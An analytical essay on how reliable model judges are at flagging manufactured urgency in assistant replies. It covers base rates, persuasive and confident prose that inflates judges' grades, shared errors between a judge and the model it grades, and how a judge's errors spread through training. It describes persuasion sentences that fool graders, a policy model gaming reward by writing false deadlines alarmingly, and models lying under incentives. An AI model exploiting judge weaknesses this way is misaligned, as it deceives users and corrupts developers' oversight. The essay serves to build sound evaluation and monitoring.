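Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers that contain a deadline or a warning. It copies most of its dates from the company's systems, so the urgency is manufactured in only 200 of the answers, or 2%. Its judge flags 90% of the answers with manufactured urgency and 5% of those with warranted urgency.

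| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Warranted | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are right, because the judge wrongly flags 5% of a group 49 times as large as the one it is meant to find. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since the judge gives the right verdict 94.9% of the time, about the same as DeepMind's judge on clear cases. A judge that passed every answer would be right 98% of the time.

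Srivastav and colleagues use Bayes' rule to express precision in terms of prevalence, the share of answers that are manipulative. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-flag rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table applies the formula to the example judge and to two of their judges, using the error rates they measured for emotional manipulation when the judge had the definition. Each entry is the percentage of flags that would be right.

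| Prevalence | Example judge | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 89% | 93% |
| 10% | 67% | 48% | 58% |
| 2% | 27% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 4% | 6% |

If 2% of cases involve manufactured urgency, a judge with 90% recall needs a false-flag rate below about 1.8% for at least half its flags to be right. Raising recall would help little, because even with 100% recall, a judge with a 5% false-flag rate would be right in only 29% of its flags.

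How much this matters depends on how the flags are used. If a reviewer looks up each flagged deadline, they find 180 of the 200 manufactured cases by checking 670 answers instead of 10,000. If the developer turns the flags directly into training penalties, the model loses reward for 490 warranted warnings and only 180 manufactured ones.

A judge's precision on one model is also a poor guide to its precision on another. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, Claude Opus 4.8 lied in fewer than 2% of scored cases when it had an incentive but no instruction to lie, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. If rates of manufactured urgency varied that much, a judge that worked well on DeepSeek-V4-Pro could produce mostly wrong flags on Claude Opus 4.8.

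### Recovering the true rate

Even when most individual flags are wrong, a developer can sometimes work out how common manufactured urgency is. The share of answers that the judge flags, $q$, combines its correct and incorrect flags:

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, the judge flags 670 of 10,000 answers, so $q = 0.067$ and

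$$\pi = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

This recovers the true rate of 2%, but only because $r$ and $f$ are the judge's real error rates on these answers. A developer usually measures them on a test set, which tends to contain clear cases. If the assistant words real deadlines more forcefully than the test set does, the judge might flag 8% of them instead of 5%. It would then flag 964 answers in total, and the formula would give a prevalence of 5.5%, almost three times the true rate. If the judge flagged only 2% of the real deadlines, the formula would give −1.5%, which is impossible.

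Errors in recall change the estimated rate of manufactured urgency less when such urgency is rare. If the judge caught only 60% of it instead of the 90% measured on easy cases, the estimate would fall from 2% to 1.3%.

A small test set leaves the rate of false flags uncertain even when its cases are representative. Suppose the 5% came from 10 false flags on 200 warranted cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, so the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to more than 4%.

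The correction fails when the text doesn't distinguish real deadlines from invented ones. Among the 100 identical renewal messages, 70 of which had invented deadlines, a transcript-only judge is equally likely to flag either kind. Then $r = f$, the denominator is zero, and the number of flags gives no information about how many deadlines were false. But a developer who had measured $r$ as 90% and $f$ as 5% on cases like the parking letter could still use those values. If the judge flagged 10 of the 100 renewal messages, the formula would give a prevalence of 5.9% when the truth was 70%.

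DeepMind's figures contain a mismatch of this kind. If the results for the clear cases pool all eight cues, they imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of responses that lacked the cue in question. Akbulut and colleagues also ran the judge on simulated conversations, including a control group in which the model was instructed to help the user reach a decision instead of arguing for one side. The judge found at least one of the eight cues in only 1.9% of the control group's responses. Putting 4.6% into the formula would give a negative rate for that group, so the judge must have had a lower rate of false detections there than on the clear cases, perhaps because ordinary helpful answers contain less that resembles a cue.

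The control group's error rate may not apply to persuasive conversations either. Persuasive answers probably contain more borderline sentences than helpful ones, so the judge may falsely detect cues in them more often. In the simulated conversations, the judge found cues in 22.3% of responses under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering.

A developer can avoid borrowed error rates by checking a random sample of the assistant's own flagged and passed answers. If $a$ is the share of flagged answers that turn out to be manufactured and $b$ is the share of passed answers that do, then

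$$\pi = qa + (1-q)b$$

The people checking need the pricing record or another source for the outside fact. If they read only the transcript, they will estimate how often the wording sounds manufactured.

The passed answers take the most work to check. In the example, only 20 of the 9,330 passed answers are manufactured, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. If the sample contained none, up to about 0.6% of all passed answers, or 56, could still be manufactured. Since the judge caught 180, the developer could then say that the judge catches roughly three-quarters or more of the manufactured urgency in real use.

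## Testing whether confident, alarming prose wins lenient grades

A judge's error rates may depend on how the assistant writes. A judge that catches 90% of invented deadlines in calm prose might catch far fewer in alarming prose, and a developer who tested it only on calm examples wouldn't know.

### Why a judge may fall back on style

One version of the renewal message reads "Your discount may end soon." Another reads "Your discount ends at 23:59 tonight. Your fee then rises from £12 to £24 a month. Renew now to keep the lower rate." A person who had just read the price schedule would probably write something like the second version, with an exact time, two prices and no hedging, while someone guessing would probably be vaguer. It is therefore somewhat reasonable for a judge that learned from human writing to treat precision, confidence and order as signs that the writer checked the facts.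 But these signs are much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model, because it can produce the second version without any pricing information.

Judges respond to presentation even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup used for headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A neatly formatted warning might get similar credit, although a judge can prefer an answer without deciding that it is true.

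### Persuasion aimed at the judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive sentences raise the scores model judges give wrong answers. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, reasoning or notation. Human reviewers checked that each solution had a traceable line of reasoning. Fourteen model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence that used one of seven persuasion strategies.

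The table shows how much each strategy changed the scores of four of the judges, as an average percentage over the six benchmarks.

| Strategy | What the added sentence says | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You gave similar solutions high scores | +2.4 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | I worked to make this clear, so please grade it fairly | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
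| Identity | As a logical model, you naturally agree with this | +1.5 | +1.1 | +4.6 | −0.1 |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked this | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.6 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | Your expertise will let you see the reasoning | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with this | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| Pity | This was my best effort in hard circumstances | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

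Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable because each one raised its scores in some conditions. But GPT-4o lowered its scores in 28 of 42 combinations of strategy and benchmark. Their average for each strategy also leaves out the cases where persuasion failed. They report a rise of 1.41% for majority appeals, but the average over all 24 combinations of these four judges and six benchmarks is a fall of about 0.7%.

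Most of the increases were small. The largest for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. The most extreme was for Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, where the average score it gave on one benchmark rose from 3.07 to 4.69 when the solutions mentioned an expert. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised its scores more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. The scores without persuasion may be a bigger concern. The four judges in the table gave the flawed solutions averages of about 3.0 to 4.1, though their instructions also gave credit for clarity and completeness.

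Combining the consistency and identity strategies raised scores by an average of 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. This test used only one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. A warning can also combine appeals, for example by citing the pricing team and adding that most customers have already renewed.

Telling the same judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution's quality helped a little. On the one benchmark tested, the instruction reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make the score inflation worse, because the judge often adopted the persuasive language in its reasoning.

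All these sentences ask the judge for a good grade, whereas an alarming answer asks the user to act. A renewal message wouldn't include anything like "You gave similar solutions high scores." An appeal to authority is the closest match, because "our pricing team has confirmed the deadline" could reassure both a customer and a judge, but GPT-4o usually gave solutions lower scores when they included such appeals. Because the experiment used only flawed solutions, it also can't show whether the judges became worse at telling correct solutions from flawed ones or simply gave everything higher scores.

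### Confidence, hedging and authority

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied *rationalization bias*, in which a judge plausibly explains its verdict by citing features that didn't cause it. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare summaries of the same document. In most tests the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. They then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone, without changing its facts or addressing the judge.

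With an ordinary prompt, judges became 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose the assertive summary. Between 48% and 67% of their explanations used language that matched the added confidence. A judge that passed the renewal message because of its tone might likewise call the message "precise", and a reviewer reading that explanation would see nothing wrong.

Telling the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made the problem worse, with a shift of 8 to 14 points. The shift fell to between 0 and 2 points when the judges first wrote notes with quotations as evidence, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Part of the improvement probably came from ties. The judges called two equivalent summaries equal 82% to 94% of the time with this procedure, but almost never under the ordinary prompt. A judge of urgency would need an "undetermined"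 option as the equivalent of a tie.

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and larger judges may behave differently. Their procedure would also need a change to work for urgency, because it let judges quote from the summaries they were grading. An urgency judge could quote "ends at 23:59 tonight" from the response it is grading as evidence that the discount ends tonight. The developer should require a quotation from another source, such as the user's messages or a tool result.

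Model judges seem to give hedged answers less credit. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared hedged and confident interview answers with the same technical content. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model praised 5 of 11 confident answers for exceptional competence or deep understanding, and rated none of the hedged answers as showing clear understanding. The sample is tiny, but this bias would matter when judging urgency. If an assistant has no price schedule, the honest answer is "I can't confirm the end date", and a judge that marks it down favours an answer that invents a deadline.

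Studies disagree on whether signs of authority earn an answer higher scores. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that researchers had found by 2024 that fake references and rich formatting swayed both model and human judges. But in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), adding authority markers to otherwise identical answers lowered model judges' scores by 0.79 points, and adding markers of popular agreement lowered them by 1.56. Human raters' quality scores for the same answers stayed within 0.3 points.

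There is less evidence on emotional tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* defines sentiment bias as a preference for either positive or negative emotion, so alarm could raise or lower an answer's grade. The user's emotions may also affect the grade, because a judge would read the user's distress along with the answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found that emotional context made commercial models more willing to endorse premature decisions, though those models were giving advice, not grading it.

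### The closest test of alarm itself

No published experiment appears to vary how alarming a warning sounds while keeping its facts fixed, and have a judge decide whether the urgency is warranted. The closest is *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer. The answer was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. The judges saw each answer alone and with explanations of 80 to 100 words, some plain and others using one of 41 persuasion techniques, including time pressure and threats.

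When answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong ones and 23.3% of the right ones. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the answers came with one.

| Explanation | Fall in rejection of wrong answers | Fall in rejection of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Time pressure | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Threats | 15.2 | 11.3 |
| Negative emotional appeal | 13.5 | 11.0 |
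| Scarcity | 10.2 | 9.8 |

Time pressure had almost the same effect as a plain explanation. Across all 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Generic text with no details specific to the question made judges slightly stricter. This suggests that plausible, relevant detail makes judges more lenient and that alarm adds little.

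The judges also accepted more right answers, and their ability to tell right from wrong showed no clear change on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in accepted wrong answers. The effect varied between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 28.5% with a persuasive one. Two judges rejected more wrong answers when given a persuasive explanation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to 64.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 39.3%.

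The judges in this experiment could check the answer against the image, but a judge without the pricing record cannot check a plausible explanation. The time pressure was also meant to make a reader accept an answer about a picture, not renew a subscription. It is therefore still a hypothesis that judges grade manufactured urgency more leniently when the prose is fluent and alarming. The related results make this plausible, but they give more reason to suspect that fluency causes the leniency than that alarm does.

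### A test with four cells

A developer can test the hypothesis by collecting 100 false deadlines and 100 true ones, and writing a calm reply and an alarming reply about each. The judge should be able to check each case, as with the parking fine, where the user has pasted in the letter. The calm reply might read, "You have until 14 June to appeal. After that, you will have to pay the fine." The alarming reply might read, "Act now! Miss 14 June and your chance to appeal is gone. You WILL have to pay the fine."

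Both versions must contain the same date, consequence and recommended action, and have similar length and formatting. Adding "94% of late appeals fail" to the alarming version would give the judge a new claim to check. Precise figures and appeals to authority may well affect judges, but the developer should test them separately.

Suppose the judge flags the following numbers of replies:

| | False deadlines flagged | True deadlines flagged | Difference |
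|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 points |
| Alarming | 45 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 20 points |

Alarm makes the judge more lenient toward false deadlines here, so it misses 15 more of them, but it also makes the judge wrongly flag 15 more true ones. The gap between the flag rates for false and true deadlines, which measures how well the judge discriminates, falls from 50 points to 20. The overall flag rate would show no effect, because the judge flags 70 of 200 replies in either tone.

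The gap can also shrink when a judge merely becomes more lenient towards everything. Cai and colleagues separate this from a loss of discrimination with a measure from signal detection theory. For a judge that flags a share $F$ of false deadlines and a share $T$ of true ones, it is

$$d' = z(F) - z(T)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. The next table compares the example with two other results the developer might see.

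| Result | False flagged | True flagged | $d'$ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | |
| Alarming, as in the example | 45% | 25% | 0.5 | The judge discriminates less well |
| Alarming, alternative | 45% | 5% | 1.5 | The judge is more lenient towards every deadline |
| Alarming, alternative | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | The judge is more suspicious of every deadline |

With 100 replies per cell, chance could explain part of the result. If the developer treats the cells as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 30-point loss of discrimination runs from about 13 to 47 points, and the interval for the 15-point increase in leniency runs from about 1 to 29. Pairing the two versions of each deadline in the analysis will usually narrow these intervals.

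Training on these verdicts would teach the policy model the wrong habits. Alarming prose raises the pass rate for false deadlines from 40% to 55% and lowers it for true ones from 90% to 75%. A model that could tell false deadlines from true ones would earn the most reward by writing the false ones alarmingly and the true ones calmly. If it couldn't, alarming prose would still raise its average reward whenever more than half of its deadlines were false.

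If the judge lacks the outside fact and true and invented deadlines read the same, its grades for the two won't differ in either tone. The developer can instead count how often an alarming tone moves the judge from "undetermined" to calling the deadline real or invented. Apart from tone, a judge may also pass a false deadline because its training contained the same mistake as the evaluated model's.

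### When the judge looks for pressure

A developer worried about leniency might tell the judge to look for pressure, but this can make the judge flag every strong warning. The rule for false urgency in *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in long conversations, covers time or resource pressure through phrases such as "must act immediately". The rule describes this pressure as depriving users of time to reflect, but a warning about a gas leak should do that too.

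The same problem can affect a judge that has the facts. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the judge compares factual claims with the case record, but it also fills in a separate field for pressure based on phrases such as "decide now" and "limited-time". It could therefore mark a real deadline as pressure even when it finds no false claim. The more careful prompt in *SCI-Defense* tells the judge that ordinary, factual mentions of the same information are not manipulation. This protects a plainly stated deadline from being flagged, but perhaps not a forceful warning about a real danger.

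Suspicion in the instructions can also outweigh evidence the judge has already checked. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database confirmed that a model had moved all 200 rows correctly. One judge, which had also received a false note from an "expert" who had supposedly screened the work, failed the run with a score of 0.70. The other gave it 0.99. Telling a judge that the answers it grades often contain manufactured urgency might have a similar effect.

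Wrongly flagging a strong warning can be dangerous when the developer trains the model on the judge's verdicts. Suppose a gas company's assistant forcefully tells 1,000 users to leave the house, and 950 of them are in danger. A judge that looks only at wording flags all 1,000 replies, and training changes "Get out now" to "You may wish to step outside". If 90% of users leave at once after the forceful version and 80% after the soft one, 95 fewer people in danger leave at once, while only 5 people are spared an unnecessary trip outside.

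For discount offers, the balance could easily reverse, because most deadlines might be invented and a customer who ignores a real one loses only money. The developer should therefore run the four-cell test separately for emergencies and sales, and set a much lower limit on false flags for emergencies. People should also review the emergency flags, because the judge that Akbulut and colleagues tested had an accuracy of only 0.573 against human labels on responses that its earlier version had flagged.

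One safeguard is to have the judge give separate verdicts on whether an answer uses pressure and whether it is true, and to penalize urgent wording only when the judge also finds the urgency unsupported. Changes to the judge's instructions need testing too. When Cai and colleagues told judges to be conservative about accepting answers, rejection of wrong answers rose by 25% on average. But one judge's rejection rate rose by 22.7 points while another's fell by 1 point, so an instruction that makes one judge stricter may not make its replacement stricter.

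## Measuring errors the judge shares with the evaluated model

A judge may accept a false deadline because it learned the same outdated tax date as the assistant, or because neither model has the company's pricing record. Both failures look the same in the results but need different remedies, so a developer has to find out which one is causing the errors.

### False beliefs and missing facts

In the tax example, the models share a false belief about the date, probably because they learned it from the same web pages. A judge from another provider may have learned the right date from different or newer pages, so replacing the judge can help.

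A new judge may flag more or fewer deadlines in the renewal message, but only the pricing record would show which of them are real.

Some cases have both causes. If the tax authority moved its deadline last week, every provider's models will still have the old date. Switching to another judge can't correct this shared error, so the developer has to supply the new date.

Researchers have mostly measured correlated errors on questions with fixed answers, so their results are better evidence about shared beliefs than about missing facts. No study of correlated errors appears to test urgency.

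### How a judge passes mistakes it shares

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have given 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

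The researchers then used some of the most accurate models as judges. They treated each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a model's score was the share of questions on which it matched the judge. A shared wrong answer raises that score, and a right answer that the judge got wrong lowers it:

$$\text{inflation} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 600 correctly. Of the 200 questions the judge gets wrong, the model gets 50 right and 150 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the judge marks 90 of the model's wrong answers correct and 50 of its correct answers wrong, which raises the model's score from 60% to 64%. The next table varies that 60% rate and adds a stronger model that is right on 130 of the questions the judge gets wrong.

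| Evaluated model | True accuracy | Same answer when both are wrong | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, picks wrong answers at random | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker, typical overlap | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Weaker, high overlap | 60% | 80% | 67% |
| Stronger, typical overlap | 90% | 60% | 81% |

Kim and colleagues found that each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and marked down stronger ones. Some judges inflated scores noticeably more for their own provider's models. The researchers plotted the inflation for each model but did not report an average. These results predict the most inflation when a developer grades a small assistant with the same provider's largest model.

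Using a judge from another provider removes only part of the overlap in errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate at which two models made the same mistake was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they shared a base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The researchers' regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with 60% for an average pair.

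In that test the judges never read the answers they graded, so they could not notice a mistake or be persuaded by an explanation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges read free-text answers from 39 models and mark them right or wrong without an answer key. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

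### What a panel's votes are worth

A developer might hope that a panel of judges from several providers would outvote a shared mistake. How far it can depends on how often the judges are wrong on the same cases. The measure from the leaderboards doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, because two judges that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The studies of panels instead record whether each judge is right or wrong on each item and calculate the correlation between those records. If judges 1 and 2 are wrong on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, and both are wrong on a share $p_{12}$, the correlation is

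$$r = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

If two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 deadlines and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors is $r = (0.17 - 0.09)/0.21 = 0.38$.

The average correlation determines how many independent votes a panel is worth. Let $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $r$ between each pair. The variance of their average error is

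$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right]$$

With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, where a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. Adding more judges with the same mean error correlation could raise this to at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

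In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, as ten judges that picked the better of two answers. The judges' mean correlation was 0.206, which makes them equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.206) = 3.5$ independent votes. They also tested three stronger models from different providers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

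| Panel | Task | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | Better of two answers | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong models | Better of two answers | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These correlations make agreement among judges much weaker evidence than it seems. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

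Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because annotators often disagreed about the label. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Item difficulty accounted for little of the overlap in errors, since the mean correlation fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty.

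Something similar could happen with tax deadlines. Suppose an assistant states 100 false deadlines, and each of three judges accepts 20 of them as true. If the judges' errors are independent, all three will accept about one of the same deadlines. If all three learned the same outdated dates as the assistant for 15 of the taxes, they will all accept at least those 15, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation.

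The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they could use the correct labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

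Using different model families did not make the judges independent either. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different providers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models helped more. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five open models raised this to 3.8.

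A higher number of effective votes doesn't always mean better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three strong models alone reached 93.3%. The number also doesn't show whether the judges are missing a fact. If nine judges each tossed a coin over the renewal messages, their errors would be uncorrelated and the formula would give nine effective votes, even though none of the judges had any information about the deadline. A low correlation between judges' errors therefore doesn't prove that they have the facts.

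Correlation can also make a difference between two assistants look more certain than it is. If ten judges each vote on 100 cases, a developer has 1,000 votes but still only 100 separate cases. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a significant difference in 79% of samples, while treating each case as one observation did so in 52%. In 28% of samples, only the first method found a significant difference.

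### Checking with a second judge

Researchers sometimes repeat their grading with a judge from another provider. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* found that models endorse premature decisions more readily when the user is distressed, and it used two judges to grade all 324 of its conversations. The first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the six models being graded, so it might have favoured itself or other Google models. The second was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

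The effect of distress was 12.9 points on a 100-point scale under the Google judge and 13.9 under the Anthropic judge, and the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.89. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effect was slightly larger under the Anthropic judge, at 25.2 points compared with 22.6. This makes it unlikely that the finding came from one judge's quirks or from the Google judge favouring Google's models. The six models also included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the Google judge graded, so the Google and Anthropic models each had at least one judge from another provider.

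The check does not show whether the scores are at the right level. The second judge gave conversations without emotion an average of 27.9, while the first had given them 18.6. Two of the study's authors scored a sample of 72 answers by hand, about 24 points higher than the first judge had. Rank correlation does not detect such differences, since a judge that added 24 points to each of the first judge's scores would still have a rank correlation of 1 with it. These differences matter little for comparing distressed and calm users, but a developer who flags every answer above a fixed urgency score would flag far more answers with one judge than with the other.

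A second judge cannot expose a mistake that both judges make. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, model judges agreed with human labellers almost as well as the humans agreed with one another, but two of the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

In the study of premature decisions, the researchers wrote the scenarios so that caution was warranted, for example by giving a would-be writer a side income of about $75 a month. The judges only had to measure how strongly an answer encouraged the user. Judges grading urgency often don't have scenarios that establish whether the urgency is warranted. Two judges given "Your discount ends tonight" could agree just as closely about how urgent it sounds, but the message alone wouldn't show whether the discount really ends then.

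A judge of a different design may also share the errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary model judges with decision models, classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They tested the decision models Jev, from TypeSafe, and Decider, from Perplexity, against fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges graded essays, dialogue and other answers that people had already rated.

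For each decision model, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all. Each of the three ordinary judges graded these cases, which gave 252 verdicts.

| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because the judges shared some general tendencies, such as grading lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch allowed for this by checking how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other answers with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three providers repeated nearly as many errors, at 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

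The errors Jev shared with the evaluated model were most common among its most confident verdicts. This is a problem for a developer who lets a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a better one, because the better judge would never see those confident errors. With the fast judges as the second stage, starting with Jev improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, though it often cut costs.

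Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why the errors overlap. The judges may read instructions too literally, lack conventions that the human raters followed, or have learned similar habits in training. There is at least one known link in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled some of the Decider's training examples, and one of the three fast judges was a smaller version of GPT-5.6. Rater disagreement is another possible cause, since the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings.

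### How training spreads a judge's errors

A mistake the judge shares with the model, one that lets a single false deadline pass in a test, could do more damage in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to test which of a grader's errors carry over to new questions. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5.

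At its normal setting, the main judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore made their judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the main judge accepted an answer from Llama only if it rated the answer more than 98% likely to be correct.

Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. It answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could previously name, none of which had appeared in training. It kept answering almost every question about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had retained most of the answers.

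To check that the 12 verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance set them by hand and left the other verdicts unchanged.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The rewards may explain why four rejections had such a large effect on Llama. If none of its 12 correct answers were rejected, answering all 17 former-state questions would earn an average of about 12/17 = 0.71 per question, more than the 0.5 for "I don't know". If four were rejected, the average would be 8/17 = 0.47, slightly less than for refusing. This estimate is rough because a model could learn to refuse only the questions it gets wrong.

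Using several judges didn't prevent the loss. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Another result suggests that the judges had more knowledge than their verdicts showed. On a different set of questions, the main judge could answer 67% to 81% of the ones where it had rejected a correct answer. A strict judge rejects answers even when it is only slightly uncertain, so judges that are uncertain about the same answers will reject the same ones.

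Wrong answers that a judge accepted in training mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, each judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The form of an answer carried over more reliably. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

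Correct verdicts about single answers also had little effect on new questions. Even graders that knew the answers improved only about one answer in a hundred, because the model can't tell from a new question what the grader would have known. A model can apply a lesson about a kind of question or a form of answer because it can recognise both.

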